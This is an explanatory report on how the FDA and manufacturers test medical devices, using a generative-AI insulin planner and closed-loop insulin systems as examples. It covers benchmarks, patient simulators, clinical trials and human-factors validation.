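Functions in the top row may not need FDA review. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that analyses users' data and gives wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature did not require a premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive. But if the planner added "a ratio of 9 would cover these meals" to its report on dinners, it would be in the second row.

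Clinician review therefore makes the planner less independent, while limits on the ratio make its mistakes less harmful. A developer who can't count on careful review should tighten the limits.

UpDoc would be hard to place low on this grid because its users are patients, it tells them how much insulin to take, and a mistake could be serious. Yet it reached the market without a clinical study because it resembled an older product. If the FDA adopted the framework, the next company with a similar product might have to test the product's conversations with patients as well as its dose calculations.

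### The ten benchmarks

The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean running the finished device through standard tests outside patient care. The discussion paper lists ten elements, and a device would be tested on those that suit its purpose and risk. The first three concern safety, the next four concern clinical proficiency, and the next two concern whether performance holds up across conditions. The last applies only to agents. The element names below come from Innolitics' account, and the tests are examples for the insulin planner.

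| Element | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies and escalating | A patient with glucose of 320 mg/dL mentions vomiting, so the planner must send them for urgent care |
| Staying within scope | A patient insists that their doctor has already agreed to double the dose |
| Calibration and deferring to clinicians | Half of the readings are missing, so the planner should decline to propose a ratio |
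| Clinical knowledge | The patient has started a steroid, which raises glucose for a while |
| Gathering information | The planner asks when the patient doses, and learns that it is 20 minutes into the meal |
| Calculation and measurement | The planner recognises 6.1 mmol/L and 110 mg/dL as the same glucose level |
| Communication | The patient understands that going from 10 to 9 g per unit means more insulin, although the number is smaller |
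| Robustness and reproducibility | Ten runs on the same data give the same ratio |
| Performance across subgroups | The planner understands patients with different accents and levels of literacy equally well |
| Agentic competence | The planner waits for the clinician before moving the ratio outside its limits |

Refusing too often also counts as a failure. A planner that sends every patient to hospital would never miss an emergency, but patients would soon stop following its advice.

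The fifth test matters most in the running example. A planner could know every diabetes guideline, calculate perfectly and still propose a stronger ratio to someone whose real problem is late dosing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, objects to the broad term "competency" for a related reason. It wants the FDA to test the specific tasks a device will perform, without implying general, human-like competence. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the FDA would choose the tests according to each device's intended use.

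A developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. Lenz points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to derive such criteria for a device whose outputs vary. For example, clinicians might reasonably disagree about whether 9 or 9.5 g per unit is the better proposal, but they should all reject 6. One option the FDA is considering is to compare the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice.

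Automated tests can cover many cases. If a planner makes no dangerous proposals in 3,000 independent and realistic cases, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of such proposals is below about one in 1,000. However, 3,000 rewordings of the same case would be much weaker evidence, and public test questions may have been in the model's training data. The FDA would allow a language model to grade the answers if the grader were independent of both the device company and the developer of the model being tested.

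### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

A benchmark can't show how a busy clinician will use a proposal, so the FDA is considering a second stage. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. *Retrospective evaluation* runs the device on records from real patients.
2. *Shadow deployment* runs it in a working clinic but keeps its outputs out of patient care.
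3. *Standardised patient interactions* use trained actors.
4. *Clinician adjudication* has clinicians judge how the device handles real cases.
5. *A prospective study* follows patients while the device is in use, and may be a randomised trial.

For the insulin planner, shadow deployment would be a good early step. The planner would write a ratio for each patient, the clinic would set its own without seeing it, and the developer would compare the two. This would expose a proposal of 6 g per unit without hurting anyone. But if the planner wrote 9 g per unit and the clinician kept 10, the patient's later readings would show only what happened at 10, so the developer couldn't find out whether 9 was better without giving it to a patient.

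Not every device would need a prospective study. The FDA also recognises that it is sometimes right to test the person and the AI together. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise have had, such as a delayed specialist review or no treatment. The Stanford trial made this kind of comparison. Many patients on insulin wait months for an adjustment, so a planner could make more mistakes than an attentive specialist and still leave them better off. This argument is weaker for patients who already see such a specialist.

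### Agents and the models underneath

An agent here is a system that plans and carries out several steps and may use other software to do so. The FDA asks whether autonomous action, the use of tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra tests or oversight, but it doesn't propose separate rules for agents. An agent that only writes clinic letters may not be a medical device, but one that controls another medical device can be, so the FDA's questions would apply to a planner that changes a pump's settings.

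Multi-step work creates errors that a test of single answers would miss. Suppose the planner sends a command to lower the pump's ratio by 10%, from 10 to 9 g per unit, and the pump applies it, but the connection fails before the pump confirms. If the planner sends the command again, the ratio falls to 8.1, even though each decision looks reasonable by itself. The planner should check the current ratio first, or send the new value, 9, so that repeating the command doesn't lower the ratio further.

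Many device companies will build on a model from another company, such as OpenAI or Google, and may know little about how it was trained. The FDA has proposed a *foundation model device master file* to address this. The model's developer would voluntarily give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, training data, known failures and safeguards, and commit to announcing updates. Device companies could refer to the file with the developer's permission. In MedTech Dive, a lawyer compares this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can keep its ingredients secret from the drug company but not from the FDA.

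A master file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its own product was safe. It is unclear why a model developer would submit one, and the FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Device companies could create an incentive by choosing models that have a master file.

The commitment to announce updates may be the most useful part. If a supplier changes the model overnight, the planner could propose 9 g per unit on Monday and 8 g per unit on Tuesday from the same readings, without any change by the device company. The company can protect itself by requiring a fixed model version in its contract and rerunning a set of test cases every night.

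### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the account in RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave the agency competing advice.

Business and medical groups disagree about how much credit a device should get for human review. The Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA should look at the whole path from an output to a clinical decision, including whether a person reviews the output, how qualified that person is and how urgent the decision is. It therefore opposes treating every tool for patients as riskier by default. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want makers held responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

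These positions conflict if a company uses the clinician's review as a reason to do less testing. Suppose 2% of a planner's proposals are wrong and clinicians reject half of those. The other half, 1% of all proposals, still reach patients, the same share as with an unreviewed planner that is wrong 1% of the time. The Chamber is right that review can lower risk, but the reduction depends on how many wrong proposals clinicians catch, and a company that wants credit for review should have to measure that.

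The FDA asks whether it could accept less evidence, and so more uncertainty, before release in return for monitoring afterward through repeated benchmarking, regular review of real outputs by independent clinicians, and checks for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of a product in one group of patients, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. The firm sells help with this kind of testing, but its point about studying only one version is fair.

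Monitoring detects harm only after patients have suffered it. Suppose a planner doubles the rate of severe lows from one to two per 100 patients a year. With 1,000 users, the company would expect about 1.7 severe lows a month instead of 0.8, and it could take many months to notice the difference. With 100,000 users, it would expect 167 instead of 83 and notice within a month, but by then more than 80 extra people would have had a severe low. Relying on monitoring makes more sense for a planner confined to ratios between 9 and 11, because its mistakes are smaller and show up in the glucose readings before anyone is badly hurt.

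The FDA is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. Lenz notes that older FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps for ordinary devices, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

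The FDA's legal authority is also unsettled, and the discussion paper deliberately doesn't address it. Lenz thinks that the paper's ideas for testing before release fit existing processes but that its ideas for monitoring may need new powers. If so, the FDA might be able to relax the evidence it requires before release but not to enforce the monitoring meant to make up for it. The Chamber wants the FDA to decide first whether a function is a medical device at all, and it warns against letting the two axes become an unofficial replacement for device classes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also finds it unclear how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

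The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA was still planning to develop its policy two weeks later. Although a first draft of guidance is a priority for fiscal 2027, Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. It notes that the FDA accepted its first change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and guidance explained them. Individual clearances may again establish what the FDA expects before guidance does, so a company developing an insulin planner should raise its test plan with the FDA in a Q-Submission before starting expensive studies.

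## Testing on simulated patients and in clinical trials

A test plan for a closed-loop device usually starts with mathematical models of patients and ends with people using the device at home. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices covers several kinds of test but doesn't set an order for them, and a device may not need them all.

| Test | What is real | What it can show | What it can't show |
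|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical analysis | Nothing | Whether the loop is stable, and by what margin | What happens when the simplifying assumptions fail |
| Fully virtual test | Nothing; software stands in for patient, sensor and pump | Performance across thousands of patients and faults | Anything the models leave out |
| Hardware in the loop | The device | Timing problems, lost connections, pump faults | How a living body responds |
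| Animal study | The device and a living body | Effects on tissue, unexpected physiology | How people differ, or how they use the device |
| Supervised trial | The device and patients | Short-term safety with staff nearby | What happens when no staff are watching |
| Home trial | The device, patients and daily life | Benefit in ordinary use, common problems | Rare harms |

The *gain margin*, found by mathematical analysis, is how many times more strongly the patient could respond to treatment before the control loop became unstable. With a gain margin of 2, a controller tuned for someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin would stay stable up to 100 mg/dL per unit. The *phase margin* similarly measures the loop's tolerance of extra delay. Both assume that doubling a dose doubles its effect, which is only roughly true in the body. The FDA therefore wants manufacturers to explain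 how the device's safety features would work when such assumptions fail.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real pump runs while a computer simulates the patient. The team needs a precise scale or similar instrument to measure what the pump delivers, and a signal generator to send simulated glucose readings to the device as if they came from a sensor. This equipment adds its own delays, which the FDA recommends measuring. A delay of thirty seconds hardly matters for insulin, but the anaesthetist in the blood-pressure example had only thirty seconds.

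Real hardware can also expose faults that a simulation bypasses. The decimal-comma fault in the Omnipod 5 app depended on the phone's region setting, so a simulation that sent doses straight to the algorithm could not have triggered it. A test on a real phone could have, but only if the phone was set to an affected region.

The FDA reserves animal studies for questions that the other methods can't answer, and it supports replacing animals where possible. A manufacturer that uses animals has to justify the choice of animal and account for differences in physiology and in how long the device runs. For insulin controllers, the FDA has accepted a simulator as an alternative to animal studies since 2008.

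### Inside a virtual patient

A virtual patient is a set of equations together with a list of numbers that make them describe one person. The Glycemic Safety Tube controller used a short version called the minimal model. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, write its core in terms of actual glucose instead of distance from the resting level:

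- dG/dt = −(SG + X) × G + SG × Gb + R/V
- dX/dt = −p2 × X + p2 × SI × (I − Ib)

The symbols mean the following:

- *t* is time in minutes, so dG/dt and dX/dt are changes per minute.
- *G* is blood glucose in mg/dL, and *Gb* is its basal (resting) level.
- *SG* is how strongly glucose returns to its basal level without extra insulin.
- *X* is the effect that insulin is having on glucose at that moment.
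- *I* is the insulin level in the blood, and *Ib* is its basal level.
- *SI* is insulin sensitivity, or how much effect extra insulin eventually has.
- *p2* is how quickly that effect builds up and fades.
- *R* is the glucose entering the blood from outside, such as from food, in mg per minute, and *V* is the volume it spreads through, in decilitres.

Suppose that glucose is 180 mg/dL, Gb is 110, SG is 0.02 per minute, X is 0.005 per minute and no food is arriving. Then:

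dG/dt = −(0.02 + 0.005) × 180 + 0.02 × 110 = −2.3 mg/dL per minute

A minute later, glucose is 177.7 mg/dL. The computer updates X in the same way and repeats the calculation, 480 times for an eight-hour night. To simulate someone twice as sensitive to insulin, the team doubles SI. The same insulin then produces an X of 0.01, and glucose falls by 3.2 mg/dL per minute instead.

These two equations leave out the stomach, the slow absorption of insulin from under the skin, and the errors of the sensor and pump. A simulator for testing insulin controllers needs to model all three.

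### A substitute for animal trials

The best-known simulator comes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the first version, which had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each virtual person had 26 adjustable parameters. When three virtual people each ate 75 g of carbohydrate and took 5 units of insulin, their glucose followed three different curves. The simulator also reproduced the delay, calibration errors and noise of three glucose sensors, and the stepwise delivery of two insulin pumps.

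The team checked the simulator against the range of correction factors in real patients, glucose records from children, and episodes of low blood glucose that researchers had induced in adults. In January 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. Three months later, the agency allowed a human trial to go ahead based only on simulations.

Kovatchev and colleagues argued that hundreds of virtual patients represent the differences between people better than a few animals do, and let developers test a controller in more extreme conditions. This argument is persuasive for insulin because people's needs vary so much. They also warned that good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in people. Developers can use simulation to rule out bad controllers, but they still need to test the remaining ones in clinical trials.

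The 2008 version had some serious gaps. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that reliable data on how the constants vary together existed only for adults without diabetes. The team used that pattern of variation for all the virtual patients, including children. They shifted the averages to represent type 1 diabetes, then shifted some of them again for children and adolescents.

The first version also described low glucose poorly, although that range matters most for safety. It left out the increase in insulin's effect as glucose falls below a threshold, which would make real lows deeper, and the glucose-raising hormone glucagon, which would make them milder. It is hard to say which error was larger. The 2013 version added both effects and began to reject implausible virtual patients, such as adults with a carbohydrate ratio above 30 g per unit.

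In both earlier versions, a meal had the same effect at breakfast as at dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review. In real patients, insulin sensitivity changes during the day, and many people's glucose rises in the early morning. The 2017 version added these patterns.

Researchers often use Simglucose, an open-source copy with only 30 virtual patients. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, from 2026, tests a learning-based controller on 20 of them and cites the FDA's acceptance of the original simulator as support. But the FDA accepted the original for one purpose, and that acceptance doesn't automatically extend to a copy. Also, a controller that does well in every one of 20 randomly chosen patients could still fail in up to 14% of the population, at the 95% confidence level.

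### Judging a model for its purpose

The FDA recommends assessing a model for its *context of use*, meaning the specific part it plays in testing the device. It refers manufacturers to V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Under this standard, *verification* checks that the software solves the equations correctly, and *validation* compares the model's predictions with data that the team did not use to build it. The manufacturer also has to show that those data are relevant to the intended use.

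If a model accurately predicts how high glucose rises when adults eat 60 g of carbohydrate in a clinic and take the right dose, that is good support for using it to test how far a controller lets glucose overshoot after meals. The same evidence is poor support for using the model to simulate a duplicate meal entry, because nobody in the clinic took 6 units more insulin than they needed.

A model's close fit to the data the team used to tune it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, though the FDA accepts it as part of the case. The team should also vary the model's uncertain constants. If a controller passes when one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL but fails at 55, its success depends on a number nobody knows that precisely.

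Developers generally use a simple model to design a controller and a more detailed one to test it. If they used the same model for both, the test would repeat the designer's assumptions. For example, a controller that assumes each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL would give 2 units to bring a patient from 210 mg/dL to a target of 110. A virtual patient built on the same assumption would reach exactly 110, but a patient whose glucose falls by 75 mg/dL per unit would end up at 60.

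The Glycemic Safety Tube controller did worse on a more detailed simulator than on the model used to design it. But testing on a second model helps only where that model differs from the first. If both leave out exercise, the controller can pass both tests and still cause low blood sugar during a bike ride.

### A stress test for the insulin example

The FDA recommends a structured method for choosing difficult but realistic test conditions. One simple method is a grid that combines several values of each factor. Here is a small grid for the adult in the insulin example, who eats 60 g of carbohydrate with glucose at 110 mg/dL:

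| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate entered | 0, 55, 60, 65 or 120 g | 5 |
| Glucose lowering per unit of insulin | 45, 50 or 55 mg/dL | 3 |
| Sensor error | 20 mg/dL too low, none, or 20 too high | 3 |
| User's delay in eating sugar after a low-glucose alarm | 10 minutes, 1 hour, or until morning | 3 |

That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 runs. The reason for testing the factors in combination is clear from a rough formula for where glucose would settle if the controller made no further adjustments:

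final glucose = 110 + 300 − s × (c ÷ 10 + e ÷ 50)

The 300 is the rise in glucose from the meal, s is how much one unit of insulin lowers glucose, c is the carbohydrate entered, and e is the sensor error, which changes the correction dose.

- entering 65 g instead of 60: 85 mg/dL
- one unit lowering glucose by 55 instead of 50: 80 mg/dL
- sensor reading 20 too high: 90 mg/dL
- all three together: about 30 mg/dL

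Each error alone leaves glucose above 70, so a team that changed one factor at a time would think the design had a safety margin. With the errors combined, the controller would have to withhold about 0.7 units of background insulin to keep glucose at 70. That takes 43 minutes at 1 unit an hour, and a sensor that reads too high will delay when the controller starts withholding insulin. A full simulation can show whether the controller reacts in time.

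The user's delay matters most in the 120 g runs, where the controller can't make up for 6 surplus units. If those runs fail whenever the user sleeps until morning, a better alarm won't be enough, and the team needs a protection that acts before the dose, such as the prompt for identical entries. The team should set the pass criteria before the first run, or it will be tempted to explain failures away.

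With 100 virtual adults, the grid grows to 13,500 runs, which one computer could finish in under four hours at one second per run. But hardware runs in real time, so even the original 135 runs of eight hours each would take 45 days. A sensible plan is to run the whole grid virtually and repeat the worst cases on the real device. An AI planner needs much longer runs, because its small changes to a setting can take weeks to add up.

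The grid leaves out exercise, and adding behaviour quickly produces too many combinations to simulate them all. If a user can rest, eat or exercise in each of four periods a day, a week has 3²⁸ possible sequences, or about 23 trillion. Ngabonziza and colleagues suggest using a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next activity based on the current one. Developers would estimate the probabilities from the user's own records and simulate the most likely sequences first. This is a good way to find common problems, but it could miss a dangerous sequence that the user has never followed, such as one that includes a first marathon.

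### From a hotel to ordinary life

Trials of Tandem's Control-IQ moved from older to younger patients. The main trial covered people aged 14 and over, and *A Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* (2020) covered those aged 6 to 13. Ekhlaspour, Schoelwer and colleagues then tested a modified version in 12 children aged 2 to 5 (*Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ*, 2021).

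The children spent 48 hours in a hotel with a parent, a doctor and other staff. They then used the system at home for three days while staff monitored their glucose remotely. Staff contacted the family if glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL for 15 minutes or above 300 for an hour.

Time in range was 76.5% in the hotel and 68.0% at home, but the median time below 70 mg/dL was also higher in the hotel, at 5.0% compared with 1.5%. The hotel programme included at least half an hour of exercise a day, which may explain the extra time below 70 mg/dL. A supervised trial can therefore make a device look better or worse than it would at home.

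Bally, Thabit and colleagues went further in *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery* (2017), testing a different system on 29 adults who used it unsupervised at home. Each used the closed loop for four weeks and their usual pump for four weeks, in random order. Time in range was 76.2% on the closed loop, compared with 65.6% on the usual pump, and time below 63 mg/dL was 65% lower. But the trial excluded people who can't feel when their glucose is low, who are among those most at risk.

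This trial also used simulated risks of high and low glucose to set a rule for recalibrating the sensor. Participants had to recalibrate it if it read more than 54 mg/dL above a finger-prick test. For the adult in the insulin example, an error that large would add about one unit to a correction dose.

### The Control-IQ trial

A *pivotal trial* is the main study a manufacturer relies on to show that a device works and is safe. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) reported the one for Control-IQ in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven US university centres randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to the closed loop or to a pump and glucose sensor without automatic control. The closed-loop group was twice the size of the control group. The trial lasted 26 weeks, and everyone completed it.

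Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. The difference in time in range between the groups was largest at 5 a.m., when the user is not eating or helping the controller.

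These results are strong evidence that the system improves average glucose. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis of seven randomised trials, found a similar gain of about 12 points. But 70% of participants in the pivotal trial already used a glucose sensor, and most used a pump, so they were more experienced than typical patients. The control group's pumps also couldn't suspend insulin when the sensor predicted a low. Some pumps now can, so the system's advantage in preventing lows might be smaller today.

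The closed-loop group reported 17 adverse events and the control group reported two. Most involved high glucose, usually because a tube or its connection to the body had failed. One person developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump explain much of the difference. High ketone readings were no more common in the closed-loop group, which supports this explanation.

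The trial also uncovered a software error that earlier testing had evidently missed. The pump could wrongly stop insulin for up to several hours or give an unneeded dose when it restarted. In March 2019 the investigators suspended automatic control until the company could send out an update. The suspension affected 33 people, for a median of 14 days, and the error caused no serious adverse events.

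### When nothing bad happens

Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as a low that affected consciousness enough for the person to need help. To find out how reassuring this is, suppose severe lows happen at random at a rate of r per patient-year. The chance of having none in T patient-years is e^(−rT). The highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of none is:

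r = 3.0 ÷ T

The closed-loop group had 20,571 days of follow-up, or about 56 patient-years, so r is 3.0 ÷ 56 = 0.053. With 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 5 per 100 patient-years.

That is close to the rate this group might have had without Control-IQ. Six of the 112 people in the closed-loop group had a severe low in the year before the trial. At that rate, the group would have had about three during the trial, with about a 5% chance of having none. The result is encouraging, but it isn't firm evidence that Control-IQ prevents severe lows, especially since the control group had none either.

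Brown and colleagues needed 123 people to test for a difference in time in range but enrolled 168 to give regulators more safety data. This lowered the highest plausible event rate from about 7 to about 5 per 100 patient-years. Lowering it to 1 would take 300 patient-years without an event, or 600 people using the device for six months. Small early trials can rule out only very high rates. The 12 young children used Control-IQ for a combined total of about 60 days, so the absence of severe lows is compatible with a rate as high as 18 per child per year.

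Data from many more users become available after a system is released. Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, analysed 9,451 users with at least a year of data each, nearly 170 times as much experience as in the trial. But glucose records alone don't show whether someone needed help. The one-year requirement also means the analysis would miss anyone who stopped using the system within the first year after a bad experience.

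### Trials of AI-assisted insulin treatment

There is less evidence for systems that use AI. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026, excluding systems that use only fixed rules, and found seven. The trials differed so much that the reviewers didn't combine their results.

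In the largest trial described, software proposed insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes over five days. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% when senior specialists chose the doses, so the software met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the specialists. Doctors accepted 98.9% of the proposals, so the trial provides little information about whether they would have caught a bad one.

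Two other trials tested calculators that adapt their meal-dose advice to the patient. Neither improved time in range significantly over an ordinary calculator. In one trial, patients accepted 79% of the adaptive calculator's meal doses, compared with 94% of the ordinary calculator's. The algorithm may have been no better, or patients may not have followed its advice often enough to benefit. The clearest improvement was in the small Stanford trial of a voice assistant, where frequent dose changes may have mattered more than AI.

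One trial compared a conventional insulin controller with a neural network that developers had trained on about 4.5 million simulated days to imitate it. In 15 adults over 20-hour hotel stays, glucose stayed in range 87% of the time with the conventional controller and 86% with the network. The network needed about a sixth of the computing time, which is useful in a small pump, but the trial wasn't designed to show that it treated patients better.

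Rodrigues and colleagues rated only one of the seven trials at low risk of bias. The others raised some concerns, for reasons such as dropouts and stopping early. They also didn't use the version of their bias tool made for crossover trials, in which the effects of one treatment can carry over into the next period.

The review concludes that these systems appear safe in the short term, and no trial reported severe hypoglycaemia due to AI dosing. This is weak evidence about rare harms. One of the adaptive-calculator trials analysed 33 people over 12 weeks on the system, or about 8 patient-years. Even with no severe lows in that time, the true rate could be almost 40 per 100 patient-years, about seven times the limit from the Control-IQ trial. There is better evidence that AI did not worsen average glucose over days or weeks, but the review doesn't establish that AI does better than experts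 or existing devices.

The review also includes a trial without meal announcements. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used AIDANET, a closed loop run by a small neural network, for one week and their usual hybrid system for another, in random order. On the five AIDANET days without announcements, time in range averaged 67.7%. On one further day they gave a simplified meal dose, and time in range was 70.5%, but with one day per person the difference could easily be due to chance. The review's abstract lists fully automated systems among those that showed improvements, but a six-person feasibility study with no statistical tests is too weak to support that claim. The longer CLOSE-IT trial is better evidence that people can stop announcing meals, although it tested a different algorithm.

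## Testing whether people can do their part

Many of the protections in the insulin example depend on a person. A clinician has to refuse a carbohydrate ratio of 6 g per unit, and a sleeping patient has to wake up and eat sugar when an alarm sounds. If a design is safe only because people do these things, they are performing a safety function, and the manufacturer needs evidence that they can do it, just as it needs evidence that a dose limit works. Clinical trials rarely provide this evidence. In the hospital trial, for example, doctors accepted 98.9% of the proposed insulin doses, which does not show whether they would have refused an unsafe one.

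### How automation changes its users

People who were reliable with a manual device may be less reliable with an automatic one. The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices lists several reasons for this besides automation bias.

*Complacency* means monitoring a device less often or less carefully because the user expects few errors. After three months of good nights, the adult in the insulin example might stop checking the pump's insulin graph before bed. They would then miss the doubled background insulin that could reveal a leaking tube.

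*Loss of situational awareness* means knowing less about the patient or the device because the automation makes the decisions. An anaesthetist who hasn't touched the infusion for an hour may not realise that the controller has doubled the dose, and may misjudge the patient's condition when the sensor fails.

*Mode confusion* is a wrong belief about which mode the device is in. After changing a glucose sensor, the adult may assume that automatic mode has resumed when the pump is still giving a fixed 1 unit an hour. If their glucose is 210 mg/dL at bedtime, they won't give themselves the 2-unit correction, because they expect the controller to deliver it.

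*Skill degradation* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. If an insulin pump breaks after two years of automatic control, the user has to manage with an injection pen and may have forgotten how to replace the background insulin that the pump supplied.

People become complacent and lose skills slowly, so a short test will probably miss both changes. Lawton, Blackburn and colleagues (2019), in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, interviewed 24 closed-loop users and parents before they started and again after three months. One adult recalled looking at the graphs about every five minutes in the first week, and less often after that. A usability test covers a person's first hours with a device, when they are probably most watchful.

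### From critical tasks to a final test

The first step is to find the *critical tasks*, meaning those that could cause serious harm if the user does them wrongly or not at all. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, explain how FDA staff expect manufacturers to do this. The manufacturer lists each task with its possible errors, the harm that could follow, the control that reduces the risk and the test that will show whether the control works. For the insulin example, part of the list might be:

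| Critical task | Possible error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a 60 g meal | User enters it twice | Freeze the screen during the entry |
| Respond to a low-glucose alarm | User sleeps through it | Sound the alarm on an unannounced night |
| Take over when the sensor fails | User ignores 3 units already on board | Cut the sensor signal and let the user manage the next few hours |
| Know which mode is running | User thinks automatic mode has resumed | Restart the pump in manual mode and see whether the user notices |
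| Review a proposed ratio | Clinician approves 6 g per unit | Mix it in with reasonable proposals |

The team then improves the design through small *formative* studies, usually with five to eight people from each user group. Participants often think aloud as they work, so the team can find out why a screen confuses them. The team then fixes the problems and tests the new version with other people.

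The final *validation* test uses the finished device. The method comes from the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (August 2026), which revises guidance from 2016. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, says the revision mostly changes definitions and paperwork.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, so an insulin system for adults, adolescents and clinicians would need at least 45. Participants should represent the real users, including people with the eye and nerve damage that diabetes can cause. The company's employees should not normally take part. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes several days, before the test, because people forget some of what they learn.

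Observers record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers in time. They then ask each participant what happened. If people fail a critical task, the manufacturer has to show with new data that its fix works, even if the fix is more training or a clearer manual.

For closed-loop devices, the FDA also wants the tests to cover mode changes, faults and takeovers. If the instructions tell users to recognise a dangerous situation and intervene, the test results should show that relying on users to do so is an adequate safeguard. A team can do much of this testing with hardware in the loop.

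Some submissions don't need a new validation test. Fiala and Maiorana describe guidance that took effect on 1 August 2026. Under this guidance, a manufacturer that replaces a pump programmer's monochrome display with a colour touchscreen should submit new test data. In another of their examples, a company changes only the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions, and a short summary is enough.

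That second example would be a poor model for an AI planner. If an update cut wrong proposals from one in 20 to one in 200, clinicians would probably start checking less carefully even though their screens looked the same. According to Research Collective, the revised definition of a user interface includes "device logic", so a reviewer could argue that such an update changes the interface.

### What 15 people can show

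Israelski, in *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, gives the usual formula for the chance that a test reveals a problem:

R = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

P is the probability that any one participant has the problem, n is the number of participants, and R is the probability that at least one of them has it. With 15 participants:

- a problem that affects 10% of users: 1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.79, or 79%
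- a problem that affects 1% of users: 1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 0.14, or 14%

If a pump has 100,000 users, a problem that affects 1% of them affects 1,000 people, and a 15-person test would miss it about six times out of seven. The test would need 299 participants for a 95% chance of the problem appearing at least once.

The FDA bases its minimum partly on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Random samples of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems, and never less than 90%. But the known problems were only those that came up among the 60 people, so these percentages leave out any that were too rare to appear. The FDA also acknowledges that the formula's assumptions are unrealistic, since users differ widely in how likely they are to have a given problem.

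The FDA defends small samples on the grounds that a validation test is meant to find the causes of errors, not to measure how often they happen. Israelski, who worked on human factors at the drug company AbbVie, adds that manufacturers used to set numerical targets, such as 90% of new users programming a pump within five minutes, and then claim success without explaining the failures. Making them explain every failure is a better way to improve a design.

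A 15-person test is a poor way to establish how reliably people respond. Even if all 15 participants respond correctly to a low-glucose alarm, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If a manufacturer assumes in its safety argument that at least 95% of users will respond, it needs 59 participants with no failures to support that figure at the same confidence level. A 15-person test can show that people understand the alarm, but the manufacturer also needs a larger study or a design that stays safe when nobody responds.

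### Experiments with right and wrong advice

A clinician reviewing a planner's proposal is in a similar position to a radiologist reading a scan alongside an AI suggestion. Most of the experiments here concern diagnosis, so they are less informative about an anaesthetist watching an automatic infusion for hours.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

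Newer experiments have found smaller effects. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images. The residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when a language model's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was wrong, a difference of 16.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 6.9 to 26.5). Diagnostic accuracy dropped mainly among junior residents and held steady among senior residents. Experience seems to help, but the mammogram experiment shows it isn't a reliable safeguard.

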